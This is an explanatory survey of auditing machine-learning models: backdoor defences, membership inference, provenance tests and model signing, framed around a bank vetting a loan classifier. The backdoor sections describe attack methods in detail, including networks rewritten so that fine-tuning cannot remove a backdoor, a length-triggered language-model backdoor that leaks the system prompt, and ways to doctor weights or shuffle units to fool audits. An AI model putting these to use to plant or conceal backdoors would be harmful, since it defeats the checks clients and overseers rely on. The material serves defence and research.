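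To apply this to machine learning, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor very broadly, as any malicious choice among the models that are accurate on average. A defence is secure if the cleaned model hardly depends on that choice. In its strongest form, the definition requires that

$$L_D(f) \leq \varepsilon_0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \text{TV}(\mathcal{G}_f, \mathcal{G}_{\text{clean}}) \leq \text{negl}(s)$$

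$L_D(f)$ is the error of the supplied model $f$ on the population $D$, and $\mathcal{G}_f$ is the probability distribution of the cleaned model. $\mathcal{G}_{\text{clean}}$ is a distribution over harmless models and does not depend on $f$. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any single event, and it must be negligible in the security parameter $s$. The cleaned model must also be accurate.

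The bank can check the condition on $f$ with a holdout test, so it doesn't have to trust the trainer. It does have to assume that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The defence must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could discard the supplied model and train its own.

### Which tasks qualify

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found such defences for three kinds of pattern. In the table, $n$ is the number of inputs.

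| The correct answers are close to | What the bank does | Advantage over learning from scratch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of products of yes-or-no inputs, with no small weights | Finds the important products by querying the model, then estimates their weights from its own data | Much faster for some functions, such as decision trees of depth $\log n$ | The supplied model must be extremely accurate |
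| A linear function | Queries random points on a line through the application and extends the line | Needs no labelled data, rather than about $n$ cases | Errors grow by a factor of about $n$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | Does the same with $d+1$ points and a curve | Needs no labelled data, rather than about $n^d$ cases | Errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$ |

In the linear case, the bank picks two random points on a line through the application, each of which is, on its own, a fair draw from the population. If the model predicts 25 at a distance of 10 from the application and 33 at a distance of 14, extending the line through these predictions gives 5 at the application. The bank repeats this with new points and takes the median, so a few corrupted predictions do no harm. Small errors can still grow a lot when there are many inputs, because the random points then tend to lie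 far from the application. If the noise in the correct answers is harmless, a refined version that uses some labelled data reduces this growth and prevents the trainer from biasing the average prediction.

The defence for yes-or-no inputs works because all sufficiently accurate models share the same important products. It takes only the list of these products from the trainer's model, and any sufficiently accurate model would have supplied the same list. For a classifier, the theorem requires an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$, where $\tau$ is the smallest size that a nonzero weight may have. Since $\tau$ cannot exceed 1, the error rate must be below 0.7%. For a decision tree with three levels of questions, $\tau$ is only guaranteed to be at least 1/4, so the limit is one error in 2,304. With ten levels, the limit is one in 38 million. The bank's classifier is wrong on at least 6% of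 applications, so it does not qualify, and loan outcomes are probably too unpredictable for any classifier to do so.

The theorems also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed. For loan applications, this would mean that every combination of age, income and requested sum is equally common.

The supplied model can be a deep neural network, because the bank only queries it. But the methods are hard to apply to the tasks that people use deep networks for, such as identifying what a photograph shows or answering a question. Nobody has a simple formula for the correct answers to these tasks, or has shown that the answers have a pattern the methods could use. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some pattern is necessary, because if the correct labels are completely random, querying the model is no more useful than collecting a similar number of labelled examples. They call their results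 preliminary, and leave open whether access to the weights would allow defences for more tasks.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

A more common suggestion is to fine-tune a suspect model on clean data, in the hope of overwriting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that fine-tuning can fail completely. A trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it, by placing three copies side by side and taking a majority vote of their outputs.

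Changing a single weight in one copy can affect only that copy's answer, which the other two outvote. A small change to a weight in the voting layer has no effect either, because the three copies agree. Every gradient is therefore zero, whatever the training data and loss function, and the update rule leaves the weights unchanged. The new network gives the same answers as the original and has only one extra layer.

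A careful client would notice this trick, because the loss would not change during fine-tuning and inspection would reveal three identical networks. The client could then delete two and retrain the third. The signature backdoor is subtler because most natural versions resist gradient descent without any copies. The signature check gives the same negative result on every clean input, so its weights receive no gradient while the rest of the model trains normally. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors, which hide in random weights, can also be made to resist gradient descent.

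Fine-tuning can work very well against simpler backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning two small language models on clean data almost erased backdoors with simple BadNets-style triggers. The attack's success rate fell to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and below 5% in LLaMA3.2-1B.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports similar results with Whisper-medium, a speech recognition model, when the trigger was one person's voice. Fine-tuning on one collection of recordings cut the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.3%, and fine-tuning on another cut it to 0.0%, even without any recordings of that person. A client could therefore remove this backdoor without knowing whose voice activated it. But fine-tuning a backdoored Qwen2.5-3B on the first collection cut the average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

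### A backdoor triggered by length

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor in language models that activates when the input reaches a certain length, so the text needs no strange words or hidden characters. A language model keeps track of the position of each token (a word or piece of a word) and can learn to use this information as a trigger. In the study, the attacker supplies some of the training data to an honest trainer, but a dishonest trainer could add the same examples. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

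In one experiment, researchers used a set of programming tasks to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before a user's question. The trigger was an input length of 64 tokens, and the model revealed the prompt every time once the input reached 67. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic, and the attack's success rate fell to about 40%.

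The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of the stories correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean start, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. The test used one unrelated task, and more training or different data might have removed more of the backdoor.

Training on examples that contradict a backdoor can weaken it, but the effect depends on the trigger. Wen and colleagues added correctly labelled examples of the trigger length to the original training data. With 20 of these examples, a backdoor that required an exact length worked 97% of the time. With 100, it worked 78% of the time, while a backdoor that activated at any length above a threshold still worked 95% of the time.

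The input filter ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, reduced the attack's success rate only from 100% to 90.5% at its most aggressive setting. Even that reduction was accidental, because the deletions shortened some texts to below the length that triggers the backdoor. Wen and colleagues stress that the backdoor can be detected, since a tester who suspected a length trigger could compare the model's behaviour on short and long versions of the same request.

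### Triggers designed to survive

A trainer who expects the client to fine-tune can choose a trigger that is more likely to survive it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* also tested triggers chosen so that learning the backdoor changes the weights in much the same direction as learning the clean task. Further training on clean data then does little to undo the backdoor, and these triggers remained effective where the simple ones had failed.

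A backdoor may remain even when the attack's success rate is zero. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that language models that use software tools can stop carrying out the harmful action while still recognising the trigger.

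## What a finished model reveals about its training data and origin

A finished model carries traces of the data and weights that went into it. The bank can look for these traces even if the trainer kept no records or forged them. It needs separate tests to investigate whether the trainer used a particular data record, whether the training data had the declared mix of borrowers, and whether the trainer started from somebody else's model.

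### Checking for a particular record

Suppose the bank suspects that the loan company trained the classifier on the records of customers who had refused consent. The bank could check with membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. Most versions use the model's loss on that example. Training lowers the loss on the examples in each batch, so an unusually low loss on one customer's record suggests that the loan company trained on it.

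The difficulty is deciding what counts as unusual, because any competent classifier has a low loss on a customer with a high income and no debts. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this in a method called LiRA. The tester trains many models of the same kind, half of them with the record $x$ and half without it, and notes the loss of each model on $x$. The tester then takes the supplied model's loss $\ell$ and calculates

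$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

If the loss on a record is usually near 0.2 for models trained on it and near 0.6 for models that weren't, a loss of 0.25 makes $\Lambda$ large and suggests that the model was trained on the record. Researchers call such methods attacks because they also threaten the privacy of the people in the data.

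A test of this kind is meant to reject the null hypothesis that the trainer did not use the record. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines this hypothesis precisely. In its setup, the trainer collects a dataset containing the record $x$ and tosses a coin to decide whether to remove $x$. Under the null hypothesis, the trainer removed $x$ and trained on the rest. The false positive rate is the share of such training runs in which the test would still indicate that the trainer used $x$.

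To measure that rate, the tester has to repeat the training without $x$. Researchers can do this with small models and public data, but nobody outside the company can do it with a large commercial model, because the rest of the data is secret and each training run costs too much. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that membership inference cannot prove to a judge that a company used someone's data.

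A common shortcut is to run the test on documents that appeared after the company trained the model, since it cannot have used those. But newer documents differ from older ones in subject and wording, so a test that seems to detect training data may only be detecting older documents. Testers can try to remove these differences, but Zhang and colleagues say this leaves a test with little power.

They recommend putting the randomness into the data instead. Suppose a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model, the publisher compares its loss on the real number with its loss on all the other numbers it could have chosen. If the trainer did not use the article, the chance that the real number is among the $k$ with the lowest loss is at most

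$$\frac{k}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of possible choices. With a billion choices, a place in the lowest thousand would happen by luck at most once in a million times. This holds whatever else is in the training data, because the publisher made the random choice. However, the publisher has to add the numbers before the trainer collects the articles, and a trainer who expects them can delete them. Zhang and colleagues also accept two other kinds of evidence, watermarks hidden in the data and long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

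### False alarms among a million candidates

Even a correctly measured false positive rate can mislead when the trainer used few of the candidates. Suppose a trainer used 1,000 of 1,000,000 documents, and a test detects 20% of used documents with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags about 200 used documents and 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. The share of flagged documents that the trainer really used is

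$$\frac{200}{200 + 9{,}990} \approx 2\%$$

This share would rise to 17% if the false positive rate were 0.1%, and to 67% if it were 0.01%. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed judging attacks by how many training examples they correctly identify at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. Most earlier attacks did badly by this measure, and LiRA was about ten times as powerful.

LiRA has since looked weaker under more realistic conditions. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested it on models whose trainers had taken standard precautions against overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely. When, in addition, few of the candidate examples had been used in training, the share of accusations that were correct dropped sharply from nearly 100%. LiRA's scores still ranked the examples usefully, so the bank could use them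 to decide which customers' records to investigate first.

The false positive rate can also be far higher for some examples than for others. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor accuses a company of training on private data. The auditor shows the judge that its test rarely raises a false alarm. The company replies with new examples that closely resemble the flagged ones but that everyone agrees it did not train on. If the test flags many of these too, the judge dismisses the case.

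Rezaei and Liu tried this on small image classifiers. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA's lowest achievable false positive rate was 0.034% on ordinary images and 32 times as high on the most similar images from another public collection. For another attack on the same classifier, the ratio was about 1,800. The company can find such images without knowing which test the auditor used.

This classifier correctly labelled 97% of its training images but only 58% of new ones. Membership inference should be easy on a model that overfits this heavily, so the result is more worrying. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks can detect that a model has memorised a certain kind of example, but not which exact example the trainer used. If a test flags the record of a 41-year-old self-employed plumber, the loan company may have used only the record of someone much like him.

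### Results on language models

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. They matched documents used in training with unused ones in wording and, where possible, in date and quality. They discarded any unused document that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. To check the matching, they trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their text alone, and it did no better than guessing.

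Guessing scores 0.5 on their measure, which the Michigan team also used for the Epic Sepsis Model. The best attacks, including one called Zlib, averaged 0.68. Zlib adjusts a document's loss for how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. It averaged only 0.59 on documents from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but 0.78 on data from the middle stage, mainly because it could detect that the models had been trained on carefully selected mathematics problems.

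When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups of documents, the attack scores changed by up to 0.42. A mismatch can therefore easily affect an attack's score more than training does, which supports Zhang and colleagues' criticism.

Attacks that use more compute can find out more about the training data. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) ran LiRA with 128 reference models and reports that the attack can succeed on pre-trained language models. The bank could train 128 loan classifiers in an afternoon, but hardly any client could afford to train 128 commercial language models.

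### Testing a whole dataset or an exam

A weak test can become strong when it covers a whole collection. Of the 1,000 customers who refused consent, the test from the earlier calculation should flag about 200 if the trainer used all their records, and about ten if the trainer used none. But the bank has to be sure that the false positive rate is 1% for these customers. If they are unusually easy to judge, the test might flag 200 of them even if the trainer used none of their records.

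Dataset inference avoids this by comparing the collection with similar data that its owner held back. The null hypothesis is that the model does no better on the collection than on the held-back data, except by chance. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, note that the held-back data must stay private, because a trainer who obtained them could train on them too and remove the difference.

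Zhang and colleagues raise another objection to cases where the owner compares a published work with unpublished drafts. Other people may quote or discuss the published version, and the trainer may have trained on their texts. The model could then do better on the published version even if the trainer never used the work itself.

Contamination tests check whether a trainer inflated a score by training on the test questions. One method compares the model's score on the published questions with its score on new questions of the same kind. The null hypothesis is that the model does equally well on both, apart from sampling error. The three models whose makers had trained on SQuAD's development set stood out in a similar comparison.

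With a language model, the tester can also use the order of the questions. Suppose an exam's questions were shuffled before publication. The tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in the published order and in 999 other random orders. Under the null hypothesis that the training data did not depend on the published order, that order has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most probable, by the same argument as for the random numbers in news articles. The test can miss a trainer who shuffled the questions again before using them.

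### Why a negative result proves little

In the example with a million documents, the test misses 800 of the 1,000 that the trainer used. Before the test, a document has a 0.1% chance of being one of these. If the test does not flag it, the chance is

$$\frac{800}{800 + 989{,}010} \approx 0.08\%$$

so the bank has learned almost nothing. A trainer can use a document without leaving a detectable trace, particularly if the document appeared only once among billions. A dishonest trainer can also adjust its model until it passes the published tests, just as with backdoor scanners.

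A negative result is more informative if the bank knows how sensitive its test is. Suppose the bank supplied some of the training records, and the test flags 90% of those but almost none of the records of customers who refused consent. That is good evidence that the loan company did not train on the second group of records in the same way as the first. It could still have used them more sparingly, for instance in a single pass early in training.

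### Auditing the mix of people from outside

The trainer's report may also describe the training data as a whole, for example by stating that half of the borrowers were women. Inferring such facts about a dataset from the finished model is called property inference.

Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, developed a version that needs only queries. The null hypothesis is that the trainer drew its data from a population with the right mix. Models tend to be more accurate on people who resemble their training examples, so a shortage of women should affect a model's behaviour towards women and men differently. The auditor looks for this as follows:

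1. It trains two models on data with the right mix. One stands in for the audited model, and the other is for comparison.
2. It trains a simple classifier to tell these two models apart by their accuracy, and measures how much better this works on men than on women.
3. It repeats this with fresh data to see how much the difference varies by chance, and sets a threshold that only 10% of the runs exceed.
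4. It replaces the stand-in with the audited model and rejects the null hypothesis if the difference exceeds the threshold.

In one experiment, the models predicted people's incomes from US census data, and the training data was supposed to be half men and half women. The table also shows a simpler audit that only compares a model's accuracy for men and women. Both audits had a false positive rate of 10%.

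| Men in the training data | Detected by the full audit | Detected by comparing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 41% | 0% |
| 70% | 24% | 0% |
| 60% | 15% | 0% |

The full audit works well when women are missing from the training data or rare in it, but it is hardly better than chance when the data is 60% men. The simpler audit, which compares accuracy, failed because even a model trained only on men was about as accurate for women as for men (78.7% against 79.0%). On one collection of face photographs, though, the simpler audit detected the missing group 99% of the time, compared with only 64% for the full audit.

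The auditor must know the training algorithm and its settings to build realistic stand-ins. Juarez and colleagues suggest getting these from patents, documentation or other black-box tests. If the bank relies on a false report from the trainer, the stand-ins may behave differently from the real model, and the threshold will be wrong.

### Attesting the mix from the weights

A trainer may be willing to hand over the weights but not the data. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) examines how such a trainer could prove to a verifier that the data contains a required proportion of, say, women. The verifier trains 1,000 small models on data with different proportions, then trains a classifier to recognise the required proportion from the weights of a model's first layer.

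The results again depend heavily on the proportion. Duddu and colleagues set the test to accept 5% of models with the wrong proportion, and for intermediate requirements they counted any proportion within ten percentage points of the required one as correct. On census data, the test accepted every honest model trained on no women or only women, but only 13% of honest models when the required share of women was 50%. Acceptance of honest models fell to 10% when the required share of white people was 50%, and to 5% when it was 70%. The test did better on X-rays of hands, accepting 53% of honest models when the required share of women was 50%.

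On the census data, an honest trainer with a balanced dataset would usually fail, which is a serious lack of completeness. This is probably because models trained on data with 50% and 70% women learn nearly the same patterns, while a model trained on data with no women lacks some of them.

A dishonest trainer can also cheat the test by slightly altering the first layer to resemble that of a model with the right mix of training data, then retraining the other layers to restore the accuracy. Every model doctored this way passed on a dataset of citations between papers. After Duddu and colleagues added doctored models to the verifier's training examples, none passed on the citation data. They consider the improved test robust, but up to 35% of doctored models still passed on the census data.

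They also offer a cryptographic check. The trainer splits each number in its data into two random-looking shares that add up to the original, and sends one share to each of two servers. The servers jointly count the women and train the model without either seeing the data. This check makes no statistical errors, but training even these small models took 18 to 35 minutes and required 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of communication. The verifier must trust the servers to follow the protocol and not to pool their shares. A trainer who relabelled men as women before splitting the data would still pass.

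The verifier could save money by running the weight test first and offering the cryptographic check only to trainers who fail it. If the census data were required to be 50% women, most honest trainers would need the second check.

### Comparing the weights of two models

If the loan company says it trained its classifier from scratch, the bank may want to compare the classifier with models the company could have copied. Comparing the models' outputs is unreliable. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that Llama 2's outputs were more similar to those of two independently trained models than to those of Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2.

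Their tests compare weights instead. The units in a network's hidden layer have no natural order, so swapping units 3 and 70 along with all their connections doesn't change the network's answers. Fine-tuning leaves the units where they are, so unit 3 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 3 in the original. In two independently trained models, unit 3 of one is equally likely to resemble any unit of the other.

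The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original numbering. Its null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. If that is true, every pairing is equally likely, so the tester can calculate an exact p-value, the chance that unrelated models would match at least this closely. The calculation holds for any training data, provided the training method treats all units alike, as most do.

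Zhu and colleagues applied this test to 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. In the cases they list, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent. One related model, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

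A dishonest trainer can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, which it computes from the input with separate sets of weights. To keep the answers the same, a trainer who shuffles the units apparently has to shuffle both sets in the same way. The second test pairs the units twice, once using each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

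The second test also works on models of different designs, and can show which layers of a large model someone used to build a smaller one. It still detected that a copy was related to its original after the team replaced individual layers of the copy and trained the replacements from scratch. Nobody has proved that the test's p-values are exact, but they were as expected on 141 pairs of independent models.

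Both tests treat a model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if its trainer taught it to imitate another model's answers, a practice called distillation. A loan company that distilled a rival's classifier could therefore truthfully say that the weights were its own, although much of the model's skill came from the rival's.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool from 2026, also compares weights. As Help Net Security describes it, the kit first compares the models' designs. If this does not settle the matter, it combines five measurements of the weights into a score from 0 to 1:

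- how the numerical representations of different tokens relate to one another
- how large those representations are
- the values in the small layers that keep signals within a normal range
- how the overall size of the weights changes from layer to layer
- how closely individual weights match in corresponding layers.

At a threshold of 0.70, Cisco's kit classified 107 of 111 test pairs correctly. The published rates imply that it missed three of 55 related pairs and wrongly linked one of 56 unrelated pairs. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned copy, but made mistakes when a model's structure had changed drastically, for example when twelve layers were distilled into four. These are Cisco's own figures, and the test pairs that Help Net Security lists do not include deliberately disguised copies.

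The score is not a p-value, so the threshold does not guarantee a particular rate of false matches. If one in 56 unrelated pairs produced a match, comparing one model with the kit's whole database of about 150 base models would give two or three false matches. The real rate may well be lower, since Cisco chose some of the unrelated pairs to be difficult. The first stage may also produce false matches. According to Help Net Security, it classifies models with identical designs as related, but separately trained models can share a design. Zhu and colleagues tested six such models that all had the Llama-7B design.

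### Using the order of the training data

The bank cannot compare weights if the trainer keeps the model on its own servers, as Cursor did with Composer 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test that needs only queries to the suspect model and the order in which the original trainer used its data. They call it palimpsestic, after parchments that keep traces of earlier writing under the new text.

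Language models retain recent training text slightly better than earlier text. The tester takes passages from the original model's training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether passages used later in training tend to get higher probabilities. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original training run. If the original trainer shuffled its data randomly, an independent model's probabilities can follow that order only by chance, so the test again gives an exact p-value.

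The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes unmistakable over enough passages. Some passages are easier for any model to predict, and correcting for this with an unrelated reference model cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten. If the supplier reveals only the generated text, the tester can estimate the probabilities from that text.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia and 12 from OLMo, two families with public training data. The p-value was at most one in a hundred million for all but four of the Pythia models. Those four were all of the smallest size, and three had become much worse at predicting text. Every OLMo derivative had a p-value below one in ten thousand. The test could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass through its data after the model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

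The experiments also found an apparently false claim in a model's documentation. Pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposedly trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset, but the test matched it to the data order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, so the mistake could have affected their results. Nothing suggests that it was deliberate.

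The exact p-value depends on the accuser honestly reporting the original training order. A dishonest accuser could query a rival's model first, sort its own documents by the resulting probabilities, and claim to have trained on them in that order. Publishing a commitment to the order before the rival's model exists would prevent this. Companies may also refuse to reveal their data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

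| Test | What the tester needs | Does it survive fine-tuning? | Valid p-value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test of Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights, same design | Yes, unless someone also shuffles the units | Yes, exact |
| Second test of Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Yes, and it survives shuffling | Not proved, but reliable in experiments |
| Cisco's kit | Both models' weights, or a stored fingerprint of one | Yes, in Cisco's tests | No, only a score |
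| Test of Kuditipudi and colleagues | Queries to the suspect model, and the original data in order | Usually | Yes, if the original trainer shuffled the data |

Before the bank can use any of these tests, it needs a candidate for the model's ancestor. It can look for one among the well-known base models in Cisco's database, but it will not find an ancestor that another company trained privately and never released.

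## Signed records of how data were collected and models were made

Even if the bank had perfect proof that the loan company trained the classifier on one particular file of 200,000 records, with the agreed program and seed, the company could still have misdescribed where the records came from, whether the borrowers consented, or how the records were sampled or labelled. No check on training can verify these facts, because they concern what happened before the file existed. To verify them, the bank needs evidence from the people and organisations that supplied the data.

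### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Source: the records came from a certain lender | A digest of the file, which the lender signed on delivery | The lender had bought the records elsewhere |
| Consent: every borrower agreed to this use | Dated consent forms, and confirmation from a random sample of borrowers | Borrowers agreed to a narrower use than they remember |
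| Sampling: the file holds every hundredth loan in a register | The register itself, from which the bank can repeat the selection | The register leaves out some loans |
| Labels: the labels show who repaid | Payment records for a random sample of loans | The lender recorded some payments wrongly |

The bank has to trust somebody in every row, but it can look for somebody with less reason to lie than the loan company.

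### Signing data at the source

Before the loan company receives a lender's records, the lender can sign the file's digest together with a short statement of when and on what terms it collected the records. The bank can then detect a later edit to the records or the statement.

C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, has a format for these signed records. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* says that existing dataset files cannot hold the record, so it goes in a separate "sidecar" file that gives the dataset's address.

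A web address without a digest is weak evidence of what a trainer downloaded. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of fully transparent language models, points out that developers who publish their training data sometimes publish only a list of web addresses that they do not control. The content at those addresses can change because of an attack, a change of host or withdrawn consent. A digest beside each address would reveal the change, but an auditor still could not recover what the trainer originally downloaded.

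Signing files at the source also doesn't stop the loan company from choosing which signed files to use. It could collect files from ten lenders, drop the four with the most defaults, and show the bank six valid signatures. The bank would have to ask the lenders what else they had delivered to notice this.

### Committing to a dataset

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that trainers commit to their data so that they can later prove whether a given record was included, without revealing the other records. An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that a record is present, but to prove that one is absent, the trainer needs a rule that gives every possible record a fixed place in the tree. The trainer can then show that the missing record's place is empty.

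If anyone could calculate a record's place in the tree, outsiders could guess which records belonged in the neighbouring places and use the proofs to test their guesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore assign places with a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a secret key can calculate the function's output, which looks random to everyone else, but the holder can prove that an output is correct. A customer who had refused consent could ask about her record and receive its place in the tree, a proof that the place is correct, and the digests that show it is empty.

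That answer does not rule out that the loan company trained on the customer's data. If the company had changed one digit of her income before training, the altered record would have a different place, and the company could truthfully prove that the original was absent. The proof also covers only the committed set, and the company may have trained on other data.

A commitment can also limit the trainer's choice of data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* suggests that a developer publish a time-stamped hash of its dataset on a public ledger, then use random numbers from a beacon, a public service that releases them at set times, to select which records to train on and in what order. If one record in ten is selected, a trainer who needs 90 poisoned examples in the training run has to put about 900 in the dataset, where an inspector is more likely to find some. The paper says this makes poisoning harder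 but may not be sufficient alone.

### An audit of dataset licences

Most datasets come with an unsigned written description. One well-known format, the datasheet, has headings for a dataset's motivation, composition, collection process, processing, uses, maintenance and distribution. Under "collection process", the loan company would explain who gathered the records and how. This gives the bank specific statements to check, but the company can write whatever it likes.

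Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, checked one of the simplest entries in such descriptions, the licence. They audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets, which developers use to fine-tune language models. For each dataset, the annotators:

1. gathered every licence that GitHub, Hugging Face, the accompanying paper and other sites reported
2. looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, since many licences cover only the code
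3. classified it by whether it allows commercial use, requires credit to the source, and requires derived data to carry the same terms
4. applied the strictest terms if a dataset had several licences.

More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". The audit reduced this share to 30%, so in many cases the creators had chosen a licence but the sites did not show it. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% belonged in a different use category from the one listed, and the site's version was often more permissive. The paper's abstract gives the error rate more loosely, as over 50%. A company that relied on the site could easily have broken the creators' terms without meaning to.

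Mahari and colleagues blame much of the confusion on repackaging, in which one person after another combines datasets and attaches a new licence. Their audit goes back only as far as the creators' own statements. They note that most creators seem to assume they own their datasets, which may be wrong if the text came from somebody else. The audit also covers only fine-tuning text as it stood in 2023, and loan records may be better or worse documented.

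### Sampling the collection records

An auditor can go back further, to the people whom the data describe. Suppose the loan company commits to its list of 200,000 borrowers, and the bank then picks 59 at random and asks them whether they consented. If at least 5% of the borrowers on the list had not, the chance that all 59 would say yes is at most

$$0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$$

If all 59 confirm, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the borrowers had not consented. It would need confirmation from 299 to lower that limit to 1%. These sample sizes would be the same for a list of 20 million.

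The bank should contact the borrowers directly, because the company could forge consent forms. It should choose whom to contact only after the company has committed to the list of borrowers, because otherwise the company could remove borrowers whose answers would count against it. People who do not reply are harder to handle. If the bank ignores them, the company can avoid detection by giving invented borrowers dead addresses, but if it counts them as refusals, an honest company will probably fail the check.

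The same method works for labels if the bank picks loans from the list and gets the payment records from the lender. But it cannot find people who are missing from the list. To check whether the company left out rural borrowers, the bank has to draw names from the lender's register and look for them in the company's data. Neither sample will reveal a second, undeclared dataset.

### Signing a model

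Once the model is finished, someone could still replace it before it reaches the bank. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that researchers had found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, any of which might let an attacker upload files under another person's name. They add that others had found over a hundred instances of malware on the site, and that attackers had published models under names resembling those of well-known organisations.

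Meiklejohn and colleagues released a free tool for signing models. It builds on Sigstore, a project that helps programmers sign open-source software, and works as follows:

1. **Hash the files.** The tool can cut large files into pieces of one gigabyte, hash each piece, and then hash the list of digests.
2. **Write the manifest.** This lists the model's files with their digests, so nobody can swap or remove one unnoticed.
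3. **Get a certificate.** The publisher logs in with an existing account, for instance at Google or Microsoft, and creates a temporary pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate linking the public key to the account. It typically expires after about ten minutes.
4. **Sign the manifest.** The publisher uses the private key once and never needs it again, so there is no long-lived key for a thief to steal.
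5. **Log the signature.** Sigstore's public log, Rekor, adds the entry to a Merkle tree and returns a proof that it is there.
6. **Publish the evidence.** The manifest, signature, certificate and log proof go into one file, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls the bundle.
7. **Verify on download.** The bank hashes its copy, compares the digests with the manifest, and checks the signature, the log proof and the account named in the certificate.

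The bank must know in advance which account should have signed the model, because an impostor can also obtain a certificate and sign a model that will pass all the other checks.

Most of the time spent signing a model goes to hashing its files. On a server with 128 virtual processors, signing the 14-gigabyte model gemma-2b took 1.4 seconds, and signing the 2,276-gigabyte Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes. The signature and log entry together took about half a second for each model. A client must also hash the files, but checking the signature adds about six milliseconds.

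The log is meant to expose secret substitutions. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore for this reason, arguing that every user would get exactly the same model. This works only if the loan company watches the log for signatures it did not make, and somebody checks that the log operator shows everyone the same entries.

Few publishers have signed their models. Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing option, according to two studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. The main index of Python software dropped a similar option after few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. NVIDIA now signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to set up the signature check on download by hand.

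### A valid signature on a false statement

Suppose 1,000 of the loan company's 200,000 borrowers refused consent, but the company puts a text file reading "All 200,000 borrowers consented" into the model's folder and signs the folder. The bank downloads the folder and every check passes. The checks show that the company published this sentence and that nobody has changed it since, but they don't show whether it is true.

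A trainer's signature also stops covering a model once somebody converts the file. Many people run quantized models, whose weights take up fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, and someone other than the original trainer usually does the conversion. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a converter who has planted a backdoor can sign the new file just as validly as an honest one. To catch this, someone has to repeat the conversion from the weights the trainer signed and compare the digests.

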